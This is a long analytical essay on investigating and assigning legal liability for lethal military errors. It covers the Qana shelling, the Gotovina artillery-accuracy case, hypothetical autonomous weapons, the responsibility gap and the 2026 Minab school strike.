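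Israel's ambassador, David Peleg, replied that the findings on the ground were "inconclusive" and blamed inadvertent errors made under severe time pressure, according to JTA's *Officials Downplay Report on Israel's Shelling of U.N. Base*. He also objected to the UN's "unequivocal determination" that the firing was intentional, but van Kappen had made no such determination. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Disputes Israel on Shelling* reports that Foreign Minister Ehud Barak called the finding "absurd".

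Twenty years later, Williams proposed a specific error. A proximity fuse senses the ground by radio, so the gun needs the same elevation as for an impact fuse. A third type, the time fuse, needs a little extra elevation to make the shell explode above the target. Williams suggests that in the rush somebody mistakenly added this extra elevation when firing proximity shells, and added five times too much. Those shells would have flown about 112 metres too far, which is most of the gap between the groups.

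An investigator should look for explanations like this one, because they predict a particular pattern. It accounts well for the nine proximity fuses at the compound, but not for the eight impact fuses there, since those shells should have landed with the other 16. Williams also criticises van Kappen as a specialist in naval communications, but does not mention that two officers with expertise in artillery and ordnance assisted him.

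The Israelis' conduct afterwards counts against them, though not decisively. They repeatedly denied having any drones or helicopters over Qana. Then a video taken by a UN soldier showed a helicopter and a drone, of a type that can send live pictures, during the later part of the shelling. Harel said the earlier answers had been given before Israel finished its own investigation. He now said that a drone had been flying elsewhere and had left for Qana only after the firing ended, which is hard to reconcile with the video. The denials may have been an attempt at concealment, or headquarters may have been wrong about where its aircraft were. Reisman doubts that anyone could have used the drone's pictures to stop the firing in the two or three minutes remaining.

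Another battery's reported miss supports the claim of error. Israel said that this battery had fired 40 shells at a nearby rocket site and missed completely, although its data were correct. Harel produced a photograph of seven impacts about 150 metres from that target. If this is true, a crew with no obvious motive to miss also made a large, unexplained error that afternoon.

Van Kappen makes a strong case against a simple overshoot, but his wider conclusion is less secure. A mistake in calculation could also produce two groups, and he does not discuss what kinds of mistake might do so. A written record of the guns' settings might have settled the matter, but his report cites only the commander's answers. A deliberate shift of fire explains the craters better than any error Israel or Williams proposed, but it would not prove that the gunners wanted to kill refugees. Reisman considers the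 possibility that they were aiming at Hezbollah fighters who had run into the compound. Van Kappen found that two or three fighters had entered it, but could not establish whether this was before or after the shelling. He also did not pursue whether the Israelis knew about the civilians, because the compound was not a lawful target in either case. This was reasonable for his purpose, but an investigator testing for intent to kill civilians would need to find out whether they knew.

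### The 200-metre standard in the Gotovina case

A court has to be more certain than a military adviser. In August 1995 Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three smaller towns in Krajina, a region that Serbs had held since the early 1990s. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, later had to decide whether the Croatian forces had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves.

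The trial judges heard three witnesses on how accurate the guns and rocket launchers were:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, discussed a similar gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. Differences within the gun and ammunition could move a shell by up to 55 metres, and outside factors such as wind and air temperature by 18 to 60 metres each.
- Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's artillery chief, gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun firing from 26 kilometres.
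- Andrew Leslie, an officer with long artillery experience who had served with the UN in Knin, said that landing within 400 metres with the first shot would be acceptable.

The ICTY's trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak, Mladen Markač* (2011), found that Croatian forces had fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin. The judges treated every shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target, and every shell that landed farther away as a sign of an indiscriminate attack. At least 50 had landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest identified target, and the judges considered these too many, too far away and too widely spread around the town to be errors. They convicted two generals, Gotovina and Markač.

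The appeals judges found no evidence for the 200-metre figure. In ICTY (2012) they pointed out that the guns had fired at Knin from 25 to 27 kilometres away, much farther than in Konings's example, and that accuracy falls with distance. The rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns. The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear which factors he had considered, but they had not explained how their own figure allowed for those factors. They had also applied the 200 metres to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres.

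The scatter formula shows how much depends on this. If crews had aimed all 900 rounds at military targets, the number landing more than 300 metres away would depend on C roughly as follows:

| Assumed C | Chance of a miss beyond 300 metres | Expected number out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Practically zero | 0 |
| 100 metres | 1 in 512 | About 2 |
| 150 metres | 1 in 16 | About 56 |
| 200 metres | About 1 in 5 | About 189 |

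Fifty distant impacts would be strong evidence against Gotovina if C was 100 metres, but unremarkable if it was 150, which is why the court needed a measured value for C. This comparison is rough, because the trial judges could locate only some of the 900 impacts and a shell may have been meant for a target other than the nearest one.

If four of Konings's outside factors had all pushed a shell the same way at their maximum, they would have moved it 240 metres even at the shorter range. But a mistake about the wind would have moved the shells in one direction, whereas the distant impacts were on the southern, eastern and northern edges of Knin. The appeals judges answered that the military targets were scattered too.

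The appeals judges also faulted the trial judges for dismissing moving objects in Knin, such as military trucks, as possible targets. Croatian shelling had hit a police car, and there was some evidence that Croatian observers could see into the town. With two judges dissenting, the appeals chamber held that nobody could rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, and it acquitted both generals.

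One of the dissenters, Judge Carmel Agius, stressed that at least 900 projectiles had fallen all over the town in a day and a half, with no findings of any resistance there. According to SENSE, a centre that keeps an archive on the tribunal, he also noted that Rajčić, Gotovina's own artillery chief, had put the margin of error below 200 metres. This is a good point, since Rajčić had little reason to make the guns sound more accurate than they were. Agius's other argument, that the Croatian army used a map grid accurate to one metre, is weaker, because a precise grid helps a crew choose the right aim point but does not reduce the scatter of its shells.

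Gotovina's lawyers told the ICTY that only 5 per cent of more than 1,205 projectiles had landed beyond the 200-metre limit. That percentage is weak evidence of error, because a crew can deliberately fire 95 shells at a barracks and five at a hospital. A gunner could also have aimed at a house 150 metres from a barracks without the shell counting against Gotovina, because it would have landed within the limit.

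Military-law experts had also criticised the trial judgment. Lawfare reports their concern that it amounted to strict liability, which holds commanders responsible for the result regardless of what they intended or how careful they were.

The appeals judges were right to require evidence for a technical figure. But the trial judges had used the impact analysis to interpret the rest of the case. Gotovina's order to put the towns "under artillery fire" could mean shelling the towns as a whole or shelling known targets inside them, and the trial judges chose the first meaning partly because of where the shells fell. Rejecting the 200-metre figure therefore weakened much of the other evidence too. An investigator can reduce this risk by assessing each piece of evidence on its own before combining them.

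The acquittal means that the prosecution had not proved an unlawful attack beyond reasonable doubt, not that Gotovina's forces aimed every shell at a soldier. A defence based on poor accuracy also raises the legal question of whether an army may fire at targets inside a town with a weapon that can miss by 700 metres. The trial judges noted this question, and the appeals judges left it open.

### When the fault may not repeat

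A learned classifier is harder to test than artillery, which leaves craters and follows known physics. Suppose officials say that the checkpoint gun's software mistook a rolled carpet for a rocket launcher. If the gun saved the camera picture, an engineer can run it through the same version of the software and see which label it gives. Without the picture, she can only photograph similar cars at dusk. The software may label the new pictures correctly because the angle or shadow is slightly different, so a correct label would not show that it was right on the day. If the maker has since updated the software, or if it keeps learning in use, the version used in the shooting may no longer exist.

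Suppose an investigator tests the software on 1,000 pictures and it mislabels three. The claimed error is then possible but rare. Its rarity alone doesn't justify rejecting the claim, because inquiries begin only after somebody has died, and deliberate killings at checkpoints may be just as rare. The investigator has to compare how likely the two explanations are, and her test measures only how often the software makes errors.

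Jamming can also remove the video evidence, because a drone that has lost its radio link sends nothing back and the explosion usually destroys whatever it stored. Recordings from other radios may confirm jamming in the area, but they do not show that this drone lost its link. An operator who had switched the link off could falsely blame jamming.

If the drone kept no record of its last seconds, the claim of a fault has little to support it beyond the word of those who launched the drone. The missing record does not prove that the commander had something to hide. Investigators can still examine the decisions people made before launch.

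## Deciding who answers in law for a lethal error

Suppose an investigator has established why the checkpoint gun killed the driver. Who is liable depends partly on what the driver's family is seeking. A court may be able to imprison a person, order a company to pay damages, or hold a state responsible. Each outcome requires different proof, so the state that owned the gun can have broken the law even if nobody committed a crime.

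### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Most discussions of war crimes start from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 defines the mental element, the state of mind a crime requires. Prosecutors normally have to prove both intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge also includes awareness of circumstances, such as someone being a civilian.

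These standards are hard to meet. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, McDougall (2019) notes that the judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga read "in the ordinary course of events" as requiring virtual certainty. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. For wilful killing, which the statute calls murder in civil wars, the accused must have meant to kill or known that death would follow, and must have known the facts that gave the victim protection.

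The lieutenant who lowered the speed setting to kill a man he knew is guilty of both crimes. The sergeant who mistook the driver's raised hand for the start of a throw is probably guilty of neither, because she did not know the facts that protected him. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of a soldier who kills a small child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. The soldier is not a war criminal if the belief was genuine, even if it was grossly negligent. Mistakes about the law are rarely a defence. For example, an officer who wrongly thinks he may shoot every adult man in a district cannot rely on that belief.

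A false report of a radar fault helps the lieutenant because the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew whom the gun would kill. He does not have to prove that the fault existed or that he was careful.

Virtual certainty is also an awkward test for weapons with a known error rate. The invented classifier that mislabels one civilian truck in a hundred, in an area where 500 such trucks pass each week, has a 1 per cent chance of attacking any particular truck. The chance that it attacks at least one during the week is

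`1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993`

A commander who knows these figures takes a small risk with each driver but is virtually certain to kill somebody during the week. The weekly figure better describes what the commander knew. But a general who sends 5,000 soldiers into a city can be just as certain that one of them will shoot the wrong person, and nobody calls that murder. No court has yet had to decide whether to consider the risk to each driver or the weekly figure. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

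### Is recklessness enough?

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without aiming to cause it. Commanders are reckless if they know that a checkpoint gun mislabels loaded family cars but leave it on because fixing it would be inconvenient. That might make them war criminals under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, but not under Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

The difference comes from the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to wilfully attack civilians and so cause death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, the word covers a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. In 2003 the tribunal's judges adopted that reading when they convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. They held that recklessness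 was enough and that mere negligence was not. Rule 156 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also includes recklessness.

The best argument for this reading comes from the duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Someone who has serious doubts and fires anyway has chosen to attack a person he was legally required to spare. If only certainty counts, an officer who suspects that his weapon is misidentifying people can lower his risk of prosecution by never ordering a check.

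In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, Cox, a former US Army legal adviser, argues that recklessness should be enough for a war crime only in specific, limited conditions. He considers the authorities for a broader rule circular. The ICRC's Rule 156 relies on "international case-law" but cites a single judgment, which concerned crimes in a prison camp. The cases on attacks against civilians go back to Galić, where the judges had relied on the ICRC. He also objects that states make customary law and that tribunals only help to interpret it. If recklessness were generally enough, he warns, many accidents would count among the most serious violations of international law, which any capable state could prosecute.

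Cox argues persuasively that people cite the rule with more confidence than its sources justify. But a reading with weak authority can still be right, and his objection does not remove the incentive to avoid checking. The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, but this does not change international law outside the Statute. For now, the ICC might therefore acquit a commander whom a national court, applying the broader reading, would convict.

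After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, Human Rights Watch wrote to the US defence secretary that people who violate the laws of war recklessly are responsible for war crimes, but US investigators had a narrower view of what intent required. The same dispute affects what can follow from the UN's finding of recklessness in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Even where recklessness is enough, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew of the risk. A headquarters that discussed six reports of wet connectors may therefore have been reckless, while one that never opened the reports may only have been negligent. This is uncomfortable, because ignoring them could reduce liability.

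### The operator and the commander

The operator is the person who switches the weapon on, sets its limits or approves its targets. The legal test is the ordinary one of intent and knowledge. McDougall thinks a prosecutor would probably succeed against an operator who deliberately entered unlawful targeting settings. A prosecutor would also have a good chance of securing a conviction for wilful killing if the operator knew the weapon could not reliably identify who was taking part in the fighting and sent it into a crowded area anyway.

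The main obstacle arises when the operator can only veto a shot. If the sergeant has two seconds to cancel and sees only the gun's own label for the target, she has neither the time nor the information to form the required intent.

A commander who orders the deployment can be guilty in the same way as an operator. Commanders also face a separate form of liability, command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecution has to prove that:

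- the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, and the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit it;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to report it for prosecution.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a commander can be guilty with a less blameworthy state of mind than the soldier who fired. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as the managers of a defence company, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The wording of Additional Protocol I, quoted in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)* (Scherer, 2016), is also slightly narrower than the ICC's test for commanders. It requires that the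 commander knew of the crime or had information that should have led him to that conclusion.

Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, so it is hard to apply to a machine, which has no state of mind and therefore cannot commit one. If a machine kills a civilian through an error that nobody intended or foresaw, the commander has no crime to prevent and nobody to punish, and punishing the machine would not deter other machines.

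The legal scholar Peter Margulies would extend command responsibility to the supervision of machines. In McDougall's account, commanders would owe "dynamic diligence", which includes real-time monitoring by people, frequent reviews of the weapon's output, and limits on its time, range and expected collateral damage. She doubts that this would help much, because a commander could not have known of an unpredictable failure, and if there was real wrongdoing, prosecutors could probably charge the commander as a perpetrator anyway. This seems to understate the effect of the change, which could hold liable a commander who should have noticed that the gun was misidentifying cars but did not, and who therefore lacked the intent and knowledge required of a perpetrator.

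The existing doctrine still works if a person misused the weapon. Suppose the gun's log shows that somebody in the platoon lowered the setting in order to kill the driver, but not who did it. Heller points to the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against the Bosnian commander Naser Orić. The trial judges held in 2006 that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators but must show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Appeals judges overturned Orić's convictions in 2008. Prosecutors would also still have to prove the superior's knowledge and failure to act.

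### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who secretly writes software to target civilians, and lets an unsuspecting officer launch it, commits the crime through another person. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers this even if the officer is innocent.

A programmer who merely knew of a defect is much harder to convict. In one of Heller's examples, an autonomous weapon misclassifies police uniforms as military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer had seen the problem in tests, but the officer who activated the weapon knew nothing of it. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. However, McDougall points out that an accessory's guilt depends on somebody else's crime, and the officer has not committed one. The prosecution would have to treat the programmer as the perpetrator and prove intent or virtual certainty.

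McDougall takes two more obstacles from the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack. Programmers usually finish their work before the war begins, but a war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict. The Rome Statute also requires an accessory to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a programmer who hid a defect to meet a deadline and keep a contract did not do so for the purpose of killing policemen.

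Companies cannot be defendants at the ICC, which tries only natural persons. A victim's family would have to sue the manufacturer for damages, usually by proving that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death. In the United States, the manufacturer would probably raise the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

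Families of some of the people whom the cruiser Vincennes killed in 1988 sued the United States over the crew's conduct, and sued several companies that had helped build the Aegis system over its design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against them on both claims. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in time of war, and the judges held that this covered the fighting in the Gulf although Congress had not declared war. They reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack, even if they have misidentified them, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would create the same duty indirectly.

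The judges understandably did not want juries second-guessing a captain in the middle of a battle. That reasoning is weaker for the manufacturers, who designed the displays years earlier in an office. Because of the ruling, no trial examined whether the large displays were defective for not showing altitude. If other courts follow *Koohi*, the families of people killed by mistake in combat will have little chance of winning damages from the makers of autonomous weapons, at least in the United States.

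### The state

A state can be responsible for a death even if no individual is guilty of a crime. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) explains the test for state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. An army's conduct is easy to attribute because soldiers are organs of the state. Their acts count as the state's own, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The general rules do not require intent.

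The duty to distinguish civilians from military targets may itself depend on intent. Pacholska argues that attacking civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake probably does not breach this duty. Some lawyers disagree, because the treaties state the duty without mentioning intent. She cites a 2005 decision in which a claims commission found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had damaged Ethiopian property. The commission did not hold Eritrea responsible for the damage, because there was not enough evidence that it had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

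She illustrates the problem with an automatic gun guarding a military base. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base at night and do not respond to warnings. In one version, the gun identifies them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander approves the attack. She thinks there may be no breach if the commander could not feasibly have checked further, whether the wrong information came from the software or the sentries. In the other version, a fully autonomous gun fires without sentries or a commander checking the target. The commander's decision to use the gun that way is then the breach, and the state is responsible.

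A claim of technical error can therefore help a state as well as a soldier. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, an event outside the state's control that excuses the breach. A design flaw might not qualify. At the checkpoint, a connector that failed without warning could excuse the state, while a speed rule written for a flat road might leave it responsible. A state also cannot rely on force majeure if it caused the situation or accepted the risk, so earlier reports of wet connectors would matter too.

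The family's main obstacle is usually finding a court that can hear the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the Vincennes attack in 1989. They settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on whether the attack was lawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the relatives of the 248 Iranians who died, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. It expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability.

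Payments of this kind are common. Some lawyers take them as evidence that honest mistakes are lawful, since the states that pay do not admit a breach. Pacholska replies that states compensate victims of obvious violations in the same way, so one cannot tell from a payment whether the attack was lawful.

In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have a legal duty to pay for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, whether or not any person was at fault. She called these violations "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. By 2022 she had extended the idea to unintended harm to civilians from lawful attacks with any weapon. Bo quotes her view that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap".

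Her proposal would make false claims of malfunction much less useful. If the state has to pay whether the radar failed or the lieutenant lied, the family does not need to examine the gun's software or prove anyone's state of mind. The proposal would also give the state a financial reason to fix the gun. But rich armies might treat the payments as a cost of doing business, and officials could use a quick payment to stop a murder inquiry. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that cause the most harm have the least reason to. It seems a good way to compensate families, as long as it does not replace criminal investigations.

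### The responsibility gap

Suppose everyone behaved properly. The weapon passed its legal review and the commander chose a suitable area, but the software did something no one had predicted and killed civilians. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem the responsibility gap. He argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control its behavior, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it.

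Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, considering whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and cannot control what it later learns. The machine chose the target rather than the commander, but nobody can punish a machine in a meaningful way. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each wrongful death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. In 2015 Human Rights Watch examined criminal and civil law, found no adequate way to close the gap, and called for a ban.

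Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, argued that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for it. He dismissed the idea of robots taking on a life of their own as a Hollywood invention, and compared a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a missile that loses its guidance. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, added that deploying a weapon expected to attack unpredictably is itself a punishable breach.

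This works well for commanders who knew or should have known that the weapon was unpredictable. But McDougall doubts that it covers every case. No test can be exhaustive, and she thinks an army could lawfully deploy a well-tested weapon that later acts on a loophole in its instructions. Schmitt himself later wrote that he was concerned that very advanced systems might learn the wrong lesson. A commander can also break the law of war without committing a war crime. Failing to take feasible precautions is a violation, but the Rome Statute does not list it as a war crime in its own right.

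Heller accepts that sometimes nobody will be criminally responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon, but replies that the same gap exists for soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no crime, and a bombardier is not guilty if an unexpected wind carries bombs from a military base into a village. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons will cause such deaths more often than soldiers do.

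He seems to be right about criminal law, and the comparison seriously weakens the case for banning autonomous weapons on this ground alone. But the answer to his question depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate, and nobody has either figure. The gap should also shrink after the first failure. Once officers know that the gun shoots at carpets, another such error is foreseeable if they leave it on. They will know this only if somebody investigates the first death properly and tells the other users.

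Bo does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She argues that responsibility is spread among the people who label the data, write the software, review the weapon, and supervise its use, and that courts should look at how their errors combine. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how each person in a targeting team can blame someone else. In it, the analyst feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risk.

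This describes how such deaths happen better than a search for one guilty person does, but it is an incomplete reply to Sparrow. Finding ten people who each made a small mistake does not make any of them a criminal, because a court cannot combine their carelessness into one person's guilt. Heller sees an advantage in having many people involved, since at least one of them may have known of the danger. That is plausible, but as the police uniform example shows, knowing may not be enough to convict that person.

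Neha Jain proposes making commanders liable if they authorise a deployment when they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Geoffrey Corn would focus on the officials who buy the weapons and approve them for use. McDougall observes that even these proposals would leave a gap in liability when everyone took proper care. She thinks this gap is a poor basis for deciding whether to ban the weapons, since states could amend criminal law to fill it. Her argument is convincing up to a point, but states have had years to make such an amendment and have not done so.

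### Who answers for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia?

The Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in July 2026 gives these arguments a real test.

| Possible defendant | What the public evidence suggests | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | They reportedly sent the drone to a particular petrol station in a city | Their identities, and what they knew about the station and the people there |
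| Commanders | Ukraine says the tests over the city had been going on since May | Who authorised the flights, and what earlier flights had hit |
| Programmers | Somebody reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks | Whether they knew how the army would use it and meant to help |
| Nvidia, which made the computer module | It denies selling the modules in Russia | A law that makes the company liable, and proof that it was at fault |
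| Russia | Its forces launched the drone | A court with jurisdiction, and a way to make Russia pay |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, and observes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". A prosecutor could instead start with the attack on the petrol station, because the Rome Statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. If the station served ordinary drivers and the operators knew it, sending a drone to blow up its tanks could be a war crime even if nobody had died.

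Russia might answer that the station supplied the Ukrainian army. The prosecution would then have to prove that the station was not a military target, or that the operators knew the expected harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. For a murder charge, it would have to prove that they were virtually certain somebody would die. Blowing up propane tanks at a busy petrol station might well meet that test, but doing so at three in the morning might not. The drone's failure to reach the tanks probably does not help the operators' defence much, since an explosion among civilians was the danger they had created.

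Schmitt's reply is therefore stronger here than Castellanos-Jankiewicz allows, because people made the most important choice before launch. Heller's comparison also fits, since a pilot steering by video could have hit the same building and raised almost the same legal questions. Bo's approach adds the people who chose propane tanks as a target and those who approved experiments over a city. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes recovered code that may show what somebody wanted the drone to find, but not who that person was.

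The case against Nvidia looks weak. The module is an ordinary civilian product, and according to The Insider, Nvidia says its modules are widely available from resellers and that it cannot track each one. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile, with markings showing that it dated from March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions. That is a reason to investigate the dealers, but it does not show that Nvidia meant to help anyone attack civilians.

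The responsibility gap would be much clearer if the operators had sent the drone to a military fuel depot outside the city, after careful tests, and it had unexpectedly flown on to the petrol station because the tanks there looked similar. The operators would have intended a lawful attack, and the programmers might have had no warning. There might then be no one who is criminally liable, at least the first time. Russia could still be responsible as a state if sending the drone near a city with no way to recall it had breached the duty to take precautions.

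In the real case, arresting the suspects may be harder than finding a crime to charge them with. Ukraine joined the ICC in 2025, which means Russians can be tried there for war crimes in Ukraine. But the court does not try defendants in their absence, and Russia does not hand over its soldiers.

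## A worked case: the strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The weapons were US Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to coordinates people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous robot. But the US military was using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the US company Palantir, to help pick targets.

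An autonomous weapon would depend on the same kind of data. According to leaks from the US military's inquiry, the planners used an old record that still listed the school as part of a naval base. If Ronald Arkin's ethical governor had received that label, its map would have shown a military target and no school, and none of its prohibitions would have blocked the attack. Minab is also a good test of official explanations because there have been so many. Within seven months, the public heard that Iran had fired the missile, that the data were out of date, that humans rather than AI were to blame, and that officers had trusted AI too much.

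### What hit the school

Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles hitting the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry and the Los Angeles Times counted three strikes, perhaps because of explosions next door. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, according to Air Force Times. IranWire reports that Amnesty International found missiles had hit the school and 12 structures inside the base.

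The second missile hit a prayer room where teachers had taken pupils for safety. One account that Airwars collected claims that it targeted children who had survived the first missile, but the timing makes that very unlikely. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 km/h and covers less than 15 kilometres in a minute, so the second missile was almost certainly in the air before the first struck. Two missiles assigned to the same building in advance would have had the same effect.

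OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports about 180. In April Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Doctors could identify many of the bodies only by DNA, so some victims may have been counted twice early on. Airwars, which looks for independent confirmation of each name, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the same two figures in an account of a UN mission's report. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives at least 156.

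Munitions experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk. Someone could have planted the fragments, but a video also shows a Tomahawk hitting the IRGC base that day, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images, worked out where the video was filmed. Only a few US allies own Tomahawks, and neither Israel nor Iran has any, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

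### From "It was done by Iran" to outdated data

President Trump denied that the United States was responsible, saying, "It was done by Iran." Just Security calls that statement false. Within about a week, unnamed officials told Reuters that US forces had probably carried out the strike.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the inquiry's preliminary findings. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had drawn up the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a top priority.

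The school building had once been inside the naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found signs of a school in later images: coloured walls in 2018 and playground markings in the months before the war. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

If the leaks are right, the fault came before launch, and the missiles hit the target officers had given them. The damage fits this account. Amnesty International treats the flattened roof as evidence of an air strike, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the school was the target of a precision strike, not collateral damage from the attack on the base.

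A precise hit is weak evidence of intent, however, because an officer who trusted the old map would have aimed at the building as carefully as one who wanted to kill children. The other hits are better evidence. Someone working from an old plan of the base would probably have attacked the school together with the buildings around it, which is what happened. A person who wanted to kill children could also have attacked the base to make the school look like a mistake, but nothing public supports this more complicated explanation.

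A US intelligence analyst had noticed the change years before the strike, but the analyst's note about the site never reached the main target database. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the two central failures were that planners missed the note and that the military's computer systems did not exchange data.

The officers who set the coordinates never received the warning, so they cannot be blamed for ignoring it. The military as an institution looks worse, because one of its analysts had better information than its targeting database. Anyone who knew that such notes went missing and still let officers rely on the database without fresh checks would be closer to recklessness than the officers were.

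### What officials admitted

Officials have admitted much less in public than in the leaks. In March, Rona (2026) wrote in *The Iranian School Strike* that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but Airwars has found no official admission. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that the "unfortunate situation" was still under investigation.

On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the same committee that his staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated" with a US strike. He would not confirm that the United States was responsible, and said the inquiry was nearly finished. But KEYT reported that the investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible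 mistakes.

A complicated cause may justify taking longer to explain why the strike happened, but it doesn't justify refusing to confirm who fired the missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately, yet after more than 120 days the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

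Cooper also called the school "an active IRGC base". He may have misspoken. If he meant that the school was on military ground, this was a new explanation, and it was wrong. The wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years, and the Asser Institute found no sign that the military was using any part of the building.

The introduction to Boothby's article reasonably raises the question of why Iran would place a school next to a military facility, and Amnesty International (2026) called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military targets as far as feasible. But an attacker still has a duty to verify the target when the defender fails to do this.

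### What part the software played

The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. The explanation given later that month was that humans, not AI, had made the mistake. Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry seemed to contradict that explanation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a summary of Bloomberg's account in a partisan newsletter. It lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes, although its headline mentions only AI.

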